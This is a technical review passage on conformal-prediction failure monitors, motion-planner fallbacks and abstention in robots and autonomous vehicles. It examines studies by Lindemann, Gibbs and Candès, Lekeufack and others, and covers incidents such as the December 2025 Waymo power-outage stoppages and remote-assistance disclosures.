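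VLA-TuG's threshold has to meet two targets, a maximum false alarm rate α and a minimum share β of failures caught in time. Podolinsky and colleagues choose it with Learn then Test, the framework described earlier, using both successful and failed calibration runs. Any threshold the method returns meets both targets with a probability of at least 90% over the draw of the calibration set. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, and the engineer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

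The two targets also limit how often alarms are wrong. If a share π of all runs fail, then

P(failure, given an alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With π = 0.20, β = 0.50 and α = 0.05, this is 71%, as in the invented table. If the policy improves until only 2% of runs fail, the guarantee for the same monitor falls to 17%, and the person who answers the alarms may stop taking them seriously.

The researchers ran 14 calibration trials in simulation, using 10 divisions of the tasks into familiar and new ones. No threshold passed in 4 to 7 of the 14 trials, depending on the targets. When one did, both targets held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm target held in 40–86% of cases and the timely alarm target held in 57–90%.

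For comparison, a constant threshold from ordinary conformal prediction met the false alarm target in 57–71% of the trials on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees the target only on average over calibration sets, so many individual sets should miss it, although Podolinsky and colleagues treat the 57–71% as a failure. The difference between the methods on new tasks is better evidence for VLA-TuG, but that comparison also somewhat favors VLA-TuG, whose percentages leave out the trials in which it returned no threshold, and those were probably the hardest.

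### After the alarm

An early alarm is useful only if stopping leads to a better outcome than continuing, and these studies provide almost no evidence on whether it does. Gu and colleagues computed alarms but let every run finish. Ma and colleagues leave intervention to future work, as do Seligmann and colleagues. Luo and colleagues used recorded traffic, so no driver received a warning.

Podolinsky and colleagues come closest. In one simulated run, a robot was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a dish rack. The alarm paused the policy, a simple rule moved the gripper toward the correct compartment, and the policy then finished the task. On a real robot, a similar correction helped the gripper pick up a mushroom that it had missed without the correction. Podolinsky and colleagues only demonstrated these corrections and did not measure how often they work or spoil a run that would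 have succeeded. Yuan and colleagues counted outcomes after people stepped in during a cup-sorting test, but their robot sought help before committing to a movement.

Stopping midway can itself cause damage. If a robot arm freezes while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing, and if it lets go, it may drop what it holds. Ma and colleagues also found that some robots strayed from the task but recovered on their own and completed it. An alarm during such a detour counts as correct if evaluators judge each step, but as false if they judge the whole run.

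Once a monitor is in use, its alarms make it harder to recalibrate. When the robot abandons a run, nobody learns whether it would have failed. The runs that finish have low scores, so a new band built from the successful ones would be tighter than the old one and cause more false alarms. To avoid this, an engineer would have to let some runs continue after an alarm, in a place where failure does no harm.

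## When should a motion planner give up its plan and fall back?

A monitor for a robot arm raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. A motion planner, which chooses a vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds, can come to a halt without one. If it has to avoid every place where a pedestrian might soon be, and those places grow until they fill the road, it has no path left.

### Circles around predicted positions

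Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built a planner of this kind in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. It uses model predictive control, which means it plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, then looks at the scene again and makes a new plan.

1. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be at each of the coming steps.
2. The engineer runs the network on calibration trajectories and measures how far each prediction was from the pedestrian's actual position.
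3. The conformal threshold for these distances becomes the radius of a circle around the predicted position. Predictions further ahead are less accurate, so their circles are larger.
4. The planner searches for the best path that meets the following condition at every step:

distance to the predicted position ≥ safety distance + radius

If the pedestrian is anywhere inside the circle, the vehicle is then at least the safety distance away.

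Suppose a robot wants to pass midway between two people whose predicted positions are 6 meters apart, with a safety distance of 1 meter. If the conformal prediction radius is 1.5 meters, the robot must stay 2.5 meters from each predicted position, so it can pass through the midpoint, which is 3 meters from both. If the radius grows to 2.2 meters, the robot must stay 3.2 meters away and can no longer pass between them. It has to wait or go around, even though it has no explicit rule for abstaining. If someone is walking toward the robot, even standing still may violate the distance requirement, and then the planner has no solution.

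Lindemann and colleagues' safety proof guarantees that the vehicle keeps its distance throughout a trip with probability at least 1 − α, provided the planner finds a path at every step. If the planner finds no path, the guarantee lapses when the vehicle most needs a fallback. Roboticists call a deadlock caused by too much predicted uncertainty the "robot freezing problem". Replanning makes it less common because the circles for a given moment shrink as that moment approaches.

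### Why 20 steps need 399 trajectories

The circles have to contain the pedestrians at every step of the trip, so Lindemann and colleagues use the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one miss is no larger than the sum of the chances of a miss at each step. For a total α of 0.05 over 20 steps, the allowed chance of a miss at each step is 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

The rank formula from split conformal prediction then determines how many calibration trajectories the engineer needs. With n trajectories, the radius is the error at rank ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9975⌉, and this rank exceeds n unless n is at least 399. With fewer trajectories, the radius is infinite and the robot cannot move. With exactly 399, the radius is the largest error in the calibration set, so one person who suddenly turned around could determine the radius used for everyone.

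In the first of Lindemann and colleagues' simulations, 20 steps lasted 2.5 seconds. At the same rate, a one-minute trip has 480 steps and needs at least 9,599 trajectories.

The union bound is also conservative. In that simulation, a robot moved among three pedestrians, and the circles contained all of them at all 20 steps in 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%), above the 95% target. The union bound adds up the error probabilities for each step, which overstates the total risk because errors at neighboring steps tend to occur together. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that such bounds become too conservative to be practical as the number of steps grows, and that newer methods score whole trajectories. KnowNo and the conformal bands for robot arms also score whole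 trajectories. Doing so here would reduce the minimum to 19 calibration trajectories.

### A simulated car at an intersection

Lindemann and colleagues also tested their planner in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Twice a second, the planner made a new plan for the next five seconds. In 1 of 100 runs, the car came within the safety distance of a pedestrian.

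They take this as confirmation of the 5% limit, but the car in the test did not follow the method as proved. A 30-second run has 60 planning steps, and they calibrated for 30 because they had only 1,500 calibration trajectories. By the union bound, the limit for a full run is then 10%. They also used the smallest radius found at any time for each number of steps ahead. Most importantly for abstention, they let the planner break the distance condition at a penalty so that it would always find a path. The car therefore never had to decline, and the guarantee didn't apply whenever the planner broke the condition. The paper doesn't report how often that happened.

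The proof also assumes that the vehicle's movements don't affect the pedestrians. This is doubtful when the car brakes, because a pedestrian who sees it slowing down may start to cross. The calibration trajectories then no longer represent the pedestrian's behavior, and the braking has caused the distribution shift.

### Adjusting the level after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), checks after each step whether the last prediction set contained the truth and adjusts the miscoverage level accordingly:

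α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here α is the target, α(t) is the working level at step t, and err(t) is 1 if the set did not contain the true value and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how much the working level changes after each step. A lower working level gives larger sets.

With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss changes the working level by 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = −0.045, and a success changes it by 0.05 × 0.10 = +0.005. One miss therefore lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.055, and nine successes restore it. The level stays roughly constant only if about one set in ten misses, which is the target rate.

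If the level falls below zero, the set includes everything, so the next step has to be a success and the level rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and the next step has to be a miss. The level therefore can't drift away, and the misses and successes must balance in the long run. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

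where α(1) is the starting level. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so it would hold even if an adversary chose every pedestrian's movements. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices. For several stocks, a fixed level led to long periods with too many misses, such as for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to 90% coverage.

### Why a long-run average doesn't protect a pedestrian

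With the values above, the bound is 19/T, which allows a miss rate of up to 29% after 100 steps. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target takes 1,900 steps. At ten steps a second, that is just over three minutes, whereas a car may pass a pedestrian in three seconds. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used for stock prices, the same guarantee takes 18,100 steps, or half an hour.

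Suppose a pedestrian moves so unusually that every finite prediction set misses. If the working level starts at 0.10 and the step size is 0.05, the level falls below zero after three misses in a row, and the set then includes everything. With a step size of 0.005, this takes 23 misses, or 2.3 seconds of wrong predictions in the middle of an encounter. Later successes offset these misses in the average, but they involve other people.

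A quiet stretch of road makes the next encounter riskier. If γ = 0.05 and there are no misses for 80 steps, the level climbs from 0.10 to 0.50, and the circles then cover only the smaller half of the recorded errors. If a child then runs into the road, there can be up to 12 misses in a row before the circles become infinite.

A large step size shortens such runs of misses, but it also makes the circles grow abruptly, which can leave the planner without a path.

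### A drone and a frisbee

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in a planner. The method keeps a separate working level for each number of steps ahead. A forecast for half a second ahead can be checked only after half a second, so the method updates each level with the error of an earlier forecast that can now be checked. The safety guarantee holds on average over time, relies only on the regions for one step ahead, and again requires the planner to find a path at every step.

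Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone that had to dodge a frisbee. The drone replanned 20 times a second, looking ten steps ahead. They ran 1,000 simulations for each target level and compared their regions with two other ways of estimating the uncertainty: resampling past prediction errors, and using a Kalman filter, which treats the errors as normally distributed.

| | Adaptive conformal | Resampled errors | Kalman filter |
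|---|---|---|---|
| Planner found a path, α = 0.025 | 83.8% | 87.4% | 97.1% |
| Planner found a path, α = 0.05 | 80.9% | 90.3% | 97.6% |
| Frisbee avoided if a path existed, α = 0.025 | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Frisbee avoided if a path existed, α = 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dixit and colleagues emphasize that their drone made smaller detours with the conformal regions. Its average closest distance to the frisbee was 55% to 64% of that with the Kalman filter. But the avoidance rates exclude runs in which the planner found no path. At α = 0.025, the drone had a path and avoided the frisbee in about 83% of all runs with the conformal regions and 97% with the Kalman filter. The paper doesn't report what happened to the drone in the other runs.

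The planner failed to find a path more often with the looser target, which should have produced smaller regions and fewer failures. Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the step size is too large. They suggest adding a backup controller, which would make the abstention planned rather than accidental. A follow-up, *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024), uses the same regions to build shields, which remove unsafe actions before the planner chooses. A planner with a shield still needs a fallback in case the shield removes every action.

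### Calibrating the decision instead of the set

If a planner wrongly predicts where a pedestrian on the far side of a square will walk, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) enlarges the prediction sets around everyone, and the robot may stop even though its own path is clear. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by calibrating the robot's decisions directly, without prediction sets.

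Their method adjusts a single number, λ, which controls how cautious the robot is. In the navigation test, the planner minimizes

distance to the goal − λ × distance to the nearest predicted person

summed over the steps of the path. At λ = 0 the robot ignores people, and a larger λ makes it keep further away. After each step, the method compares the robot's actual distance d(t) from the nearest person with a target of 2 meters. Apart from scaling, the update is

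λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (2 − d(t))

where η is the step size. The robot becomes more cautious when someone is closer than 2 meters and bolder when everyone is further away. A wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian has no effect on λ as long as that person stays distant.

The guarantee again concerns a long-run average, here of the loss from the robot's decisions. It also requires a setting of λ cautious enough to bring the loss down within a known number of steps. Such a setting always exists for prediction sets, because a set can include every possible outcome. It may not exist for decisions, as Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge, because a cyclist can ride into a robot even when it is standing still.

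They tested the method on drone video of a busy campus area, where a simulated robot had to cross among the recorded pedestrians.

| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m |
| ACI | 0 | 27.2 s | yes | 0.08 m |
| ACI | 0.01 | 26.7 s | yes | 0.80 m |
| ACI | 0.1 | 24.7 s | yes | 0.79 m |
| Calibrated decisions | 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m |
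| Calibrated decisions | 100 | 17.4 s | no | 1.14 m |
| Calibrated decisions | 500 | 17.3 s | no | 1.12 m |
| Calibrated decisions | 1,000 | 16.2 s | no | 1.27 m |
| Always cautious | – | never arrived | no | 2.27 m |

With a large enough step size, the robot that calibrated its decisions crossed without a collision and in about two-thirds of the time the ACI robot took. The ACI robot stopped whenever its working level fell to zero and its prediction sets became infinite. Stopping didn't always prevent collisions, because pedestrians sometimes walked into the stationary robot.

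Some of this comes from the setup, since the people in the video couldn't see the robot and real pedestrians would often have walked around it. The ACI planner also had a target of α = 0.01. At a step size of 0.1, a single miss lowers its working level from 0.01 to −0.089, and the robot then needs about 90 successes before its sets can become finite again. It would probably have frozen less often with a looser target. All the results come from one scene with the same start and goal, so each row describes a single crossing.

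The table also shows that a large average distance from people doesn't rule out a collision. The robot with a step size of 50 averaged 3.3 meters from the nearest person and still had a collision. So did the robot that ignored people, which averaged 4.1 meters, about twice the target. The better results at larger step sizes therefore come from how quickly the robot reacted to people nearby, which the guarantee on the average distance doesn't cover.

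In a simulated factory, Lekeufack and colleagues used the same kind of update to set the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picks up items. The belt slowed when too many grasps failed, and the average failure rate stayed within its 5% limit. An average limit suits this task better because later successful grasps can offset a dropped item.

### What a vehicle never learns when it declines

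ACI can update its level whether or not the vehicle moves, because the vehicle observes where the pedestrians went either way. Feedback on decisions is harder to get. If an autonomous car declines to pull out into a gap in traffic, it can't observe whether the gap was large enough. It can record when the next car arrives, but that driver might have slowed down if the autonomous car had pulled out.

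This partial feedback can make a system too cautious. Each accident or near miss is a reason to raise the confidence threshold, but needless abstentions leave no record that would justify lowering it.

Lee and colleagues address the problem for language models that can answer "I don't know". A user gives each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but never supplies the correct one. The method, ExAUL, chooses at random from a list of thresholds and gradually becomes more likely to choose those that have led to lower losses.

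The method also gets more information from each piece of feedback, which Lee and colleagues call "feedback unlocking". Suppose the model's confidence in an answer is 0.80 and the current threshold is 0.70, so it answers, and the answer is wrong. The model would have given the same answer at any threshold up to 0.80, so the method can penalize all of those thresholds for the error. If the current threshold were 0.90 instead, the model would decline to answer, and the method could penalize every threshold above 0.80 for abstaining, but it would get no information about the lower ones.

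The loss is

(a + λd) / (1 + λ)

Here a is 1 for an abstention and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention. The weight λ grows with the number of rounds. A right answer has no loss, and an abstention has α + 1/λ times the loss of a wrong answer. With α = 0.10 and λ = 100, the ratio is 0.11. This is close to Chow's rule with the penalty for an abstention set to the target error rate.

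Lee and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the selective risk exceeds its target by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, even if an adversary chooses the questions. Without feedback unlocking, the guaranteed learning rate would be much slower, and with 100 possible thresholds the bound on the extra loss would be about ten times as large.

The random choice of thresholds makes such a method hard to use in a car. To discover that a strict threshold is too strict, the system must sometimes try a looser one and act where it would otherwise have declined. This risks a crash, whereas a chatbot doing the same risks only a thumbs-down. A simulator can provide the missing feedback more safely by carrying out the declined action, but the result is only as good as the simulated traffic. Lekeufack and colleagues see the same need in a version of their method that calibrates on stored data,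 because it has to calculate what would have happened if the robot had decided differently.

### Keeping a way out at every step

The planners described so far look for a fallback only after their plan has failed, when it may be too late to find one. A drone that loses its camera over a city may be above trees or a road, where it can't land safely. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore has the planner keep a safe fallback available at all times.

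The method starts from a "recovery set", a set of states in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely without its learned perception system. For the drone, it contains the states in which the drone is motionless on the ground. At every step the planner computes two plans. The normal plan pursues the task using the camera. The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only sensors that still work when the perception system fails, such as motion sensors. The planner may take a normal step only if a fallback plan will still exist afterwards.

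This restricts the vehicle even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a car has checked the next 15 meters of its lane and must be able to stop within them if its camera fails. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it has to stay below about 12 m/s, ignoring reaction time, because stopping from 15 m/s would take 22.5 meters. The fallback also depends on nobody stepping into those 15 meters, and a car stopped in a traffic lane belongs in a recovery set only if nobody drives into it.

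A monitor triggers the switch from the normal plan to the fallback. The engineer first chooses how large an error in the estimated position the normal plan should tolerate. A large tolerance makes normal driving more cautious, while a small one triggers the fallback more often. An anomaly detector then gives each camera image a score, and a conformal method sets the score at which the vehicle switches, using trial runs in which the perception system failed. As in Luo and colleagues' warning system, calibrating on failures limits how often the monitor misses one, even if the score separates failures from normal operation poorly. The guarantee is that the vehicle stays within its safety limits for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ.

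Sinha and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway while taxiing. Its neural network was trained on images of clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into the run, the network's position estimates immediately became unreliable, and without a fallback the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs shown. The researchers report that their framework kept the aircraft safe with few false alarms, and that calibration took far fewer examples than retraining the network would have. The engineer still has to anticipate the new condition and collect examples of it, so calibrating on rain does not guarantee detection of failures in snow.

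### Crowds, camera images and real vehicles

In a crowd, more circles have to be right at once. If an engineer divides a total α of 0.05 among 10 pedestrians and 20 steps, each circle gets 0.00025 and calibration needs at least 3,999 trajectories. Lindemann and colleagues avoid dividing α among pedestrians by using the largest error among all of them at each step, but their method doesn't yet handle a changing number of people.

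*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) also considers computing time. Its planner estimates how likely each moving obstacle is to come too close. It uses an accurate but slow predictor for the most dangerous obstacles and a simple one for the others, and calibrates the radius separately for each predictor. The simple predictor's radius is larger, which leaves the planner fewer paths. The planner ignores obstacles with a negligible estimated risk, so the safety guarantee doesn't cover them. In simulations of dense scenes, combining the predictors balanced avoiding collisions and reaching the goal quickly better than any single predictor did.

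*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) has the clearest use of physical vehicles among the driving and navigation tests discussed here. It tests its method on Donkey Cars, which are small racing cars that steer by camera, as well as on a simulated racing car and a simulated balancing task. The Donkey Cars have no separate planner, because a neural network turns images directly into steering commands. A second network uses the most recent images to estimate the probability that the car will stay on the track for a given number of frames. Conformal calibration then adjusts these estimates so that the car stays on the track about 80% of the time when the adjusted estimate is 80%.

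Chow's rule needs this kind of probability. Mao and colleagues found that, over long periods, such probabilities were easier to predict than a simple "safe" or "unsafe" label. But they left the steering network unchanged and did not use the estimates to trigger a fallback, so their tests don't show whether slowing down would have prevented crashes.

Geng and colleagues check a vehicle's safety before it drives. They use conformal prediction to bound the perception system's error, then calculate every state the vehicle could reach if the error stays within that bound. If none of those states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe over the whole period with the chosen probability. If the bound is too loose, the calculation quickly becomes useless because uncertainty accumulates from step to step.

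Some methods set different error limits for different situations. Lidar, for example, may measure well on a straight but poorly at angles where walls reflect its beams away. If the position error is at most 10 cm on straights and 50 cm in corners, a single limit would have to be 50 cm everywhere. In studies of a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar and a simple simulated car on a hill, separate limits led to much smaller sets of reachable states than limits that vary only with time. An engineer could also use such an analysis to find situations where safety can't be shown and have the vehicle slow down before it reaches them, which would leave more time for a fallback than waiting until no path remains.

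## Is stopping safe?

Most abstention rules treat the fallback, such as stopping or asking a person for help, as harmless and always available. Chow's rule assigns it a fixed penalty, and in Wang and Dobriban's driving experiment a stopped car never caused a collision. On a public road, a stopped car can block a fire engine, and the person called on to help may be busy or mistaken. Operators of driverless cars have not generally said whether they use conformal methods, so how their cars behave is evidence about abstention but not about conformal prediction.

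### The minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International's J3016 standard, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Under the standard, the vehicle may stop in its own lane or make a longer maneuver to get out of traffic, depending on what has failed and where it is. The risk is therefore minimal only relative to what the vehicle can still do, and it may still be high.

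UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a driver must be ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to do so for ten seconds or more, the vehicle turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 108 km/h takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 meters, and the car can end up stationary in a motorway lane. In the United States, voluntary federal guidance from 2017 encourages developers to document how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition. California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles requires a vehicle to be able to stop completely if its operator cannot take control.

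These rules mainly cover how a vehicle comes to a stop. A robotaxi also needs a way to get moving again, because nobody on board can drive it away.

### Harm on the way to a stop

A fallback maneuver can injure someone before the vehicle reaches its final position. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report the following month, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and responded by moving out of traffic.

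Staying in the lane would have been better, but the car chose its fallback with the same software that had misread the collision. Even a recovery plan that doesn't rely on the failed perception system, like the one Sinha and colleagues describe, would have needed a sensor that could detect a person under the car.

Needless braking is a more ordinary hazard. In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its test vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Uber had added its one-second delay to avoid this kind of hazard.

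Two collisions are not enough to estimate how dangerous a false alarm is. An engineer setting a braking threshold would need to know how many needless stops happen for each rear-end collision. Crash reports leave out stops that ended without a collision, so the engineer can't get that number from them.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark at major intersections. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what its robotaxis did next.

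Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Before doing so, however, the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that this was the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

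On the day of a San Francisco power outage in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. At a city hearing the following March, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). A video shown at the hearing included fire trucks and buses stuck behind the robotaxis.

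Dividing 1,600 by 7,000 would not give an abstention rate, because some cars may have stopped for traffic or for another robotaxi in the way, and one car could have stopped several times.

The backlog also made it harder for the city to get the cars moved. The city's emergency director testified that her department made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. One of its dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* also reports. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed the assistants' responses and the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The company and the city agreed that operators rely too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

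During the outage, Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending its whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars would cross dark intersections "more decisively", and it promised to revise its emergency procedures.

The software change reduces abstention in one recognizable situation. It makes sense if the assistants nearly always confirmed what the car had planned, because most of the requests would then have been false alarms. Waymo has not published how often the assistants rejected a car's plan, so outsiders can't tell how many errors the confirmation checks prevented. At some of the dark intersections, police were directing traffic by hand, and treating the signal as a four-way stop there would have been wrong.

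KQED reported that Waymo cars were involved in another traffic breakdown in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. Robotaxis in Wuhan, China, also stopped that spring, but a system malfunction caused this, not a judgment of uncertainty, so a different abstention threshold would not have prevented it.

### Why a whole fleet can abstain at once

An abstention rate measured on ordinary days is a poor guide to how many assistants a fleet needs. Suppose an operator has 1,000 cars, and each makes 200 decisions an hour that an abstention rule can send to a person, for a total of 200,000. If an assistant takes 20 seconds per request, the workload depends on the abstention rate as follows.

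| Abstention rate | Requests per hour | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | about 6 |
| 2% | 4,000 | about 22 |
| 10% | 20,000 | about 111 |

At 0.5%, six assistants would be busy 93% of the time. If requests arrive at random and answer times vary as simple queueing models assume, a car would wait an average of about 36 seconds before an assistant looked at its request. With eight assistants, the average wait would be about two seconds.

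Cars in the same city share weather, roads, software and traffic signals, so they do not abstain independently of one another. A power cut, for example, can make hundreds of them uncertain within minutes. If they did abstain independently, the number of requests would vary little from hour to hour and would exceed 1,100 in fewer than one hour in 1,000, so eight assistants would almost always be enough.

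The long-run average abstention rate does not show this risk. A fleet that abstains on 0.4% of decisions in 99 hours out of 100, and on 10% in the remaining hour, averages about 0.5%. Staffing based on that average would provide about a twentieth of the assistants needed in the hour with 10% abstentions.

Suppose the rate jumps to 10% with only six assistants on duty, and every car that sends a request stands still until it gets an answer. A moving car now sends a request about every three minutes, but the assistants can answer only 18 requests a minute for the whole fleet. The number of moving cars falls to about 54, which together send 18 requests a minute. The other 946 or so wait an average of more than 50 minutes each.

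On a real street, the waiting cars would also get in each other's way. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco outage. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately.

The harm from an abstention therefore depends on how many other cars are abstaining. Under Chow's rule, a long queue lowers the confidence threshold for acting, just as a truck close behind the car does. An operator could send the current waiting time to every car so that the threshold adjusts automatically. This could be dangerous because whatever made the cars uncertain may also have made their probabilities unreliable, and the lower threshold would let them act on those probabilities.

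When many cars face the same question, it would be safer to answer it once. For example, one person could confirm that a district has lost power and send this information to every car there, which could replace thousands of requests. Waymo's fleet-wide outage information seems to work this way. This approach helps only with causes the operator can identify and describe to the cars, and each intersection may still have its own complication, such as a police officer in the middle of it.

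### What operators disclosed about remote assistance

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their vehicles remotely. None of the replies mentions conformal methods. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles get such help, and several treated the figure as confidential business information. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate an abstention rate or check whether a company has enough remote assistants.

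Waymo, which gave the most detail about staffing, told the senator in its letter that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. If each request took 20 seconds, as in the invented example, 70 assistants could handle at most 12,600 requests an hour, or about four for each of 3,000 vehicles.

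The real limit could be higher, because Waymo's software resolves most of its requests itself before an assistant answers and sometimes sends a request even when it could confidently proceed. It could also be lower, because assistants may handle only the types of request they are certified for, so some of the 70 may be unable to help with a particular surge.

Most of the companies also gave figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. The figures below come from the senator's report, and a dash means the report gives no figure.

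| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US centers), 250 ms (overseas centers) | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sees the wide range as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold, and notes that the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. It cites research finding that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote advice.

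For a stopped car, the wait for a person to respond matters more than signal delay. Waymo's letter gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds", but averages from ordinary operation do not indicate how long the wait becomes in an emergency. During the San Francisco outage there were nearly 1,600 two-minute stoppages, each 480 times as long as a 250-millisecond signal delay.

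The companies all say their vehicles remain safe without an assistant. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless truck would carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request went unanswered. Motional's vehicles typically stop, or are already moving very slowly, when they ask for help. If the assistant can't resolve the problem, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to it. Stopping can protect the vehicle from a collision but still leave other road users stuck behind it.

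Some companies can move a stranded vehicle remotely. As a last resort, Tesla lets its remote assistants drive one directly at up to 10 mph, so the vehicle doesn't have to wait for a first responder or a company employee. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move out of the lane at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

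Operators can also limit the number of vehicles that might need help. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more assistants or transfer requests to another center. Reducing the number of robotaxis is the only measure in the letters that directly links the size of the active fleet to the capacity of its assistants. It works best when requests for help build slowly, because withdrawing a car from service doesn't help if it has already stopped at a dark intersection.

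Better software can reduce the need for assistance too. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has fallen to about 6%, which the company attributes to improvements in changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These percentages are shares of remote interactions, so they don't show how far the total has fallen.

### When the helper gives the wrong answer

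KnowNo's guarantee depends on a person always choosing correctly when the right option is available. An incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, shows how important this assumption can be.

According to the NTSB, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", and the car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including one that followed the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

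The car abstained at the right moment and asked a clear question with two possible answers. The abstention would probably count as a success in a selective-prediction test. The error came from the fallback, which replaced a safe action with an illegal one.

The senator's report suggests that the assistant may have lacked a US driver's license or seen outdated images. According to the NTSB, the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so an overseas connection can't be the explanation. The report also cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' claim that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question that was sent to the assistant because the car's software couldn't answer it with confidence.

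A wrong "Yes" would only have kept the car waiting behind a bus that it could legally pass, whereas a wrong "No" put children at risk. An operator could therefore require a second assistant to agree before an answer releases a car from this kind of stop. The extra check would add to the workload, and the same trade-off caused trouble in San Francisco.

### Cars that should have declined

Needless stops are easy to notice, but a failure to stop may attract attention only after a near miss. Waymo's recall filings describe several cases where its cars failed to stop or started again too soon.

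NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The filing also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. A car that must avoid blocking an ambulance can't respond to every doubt by standing still. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

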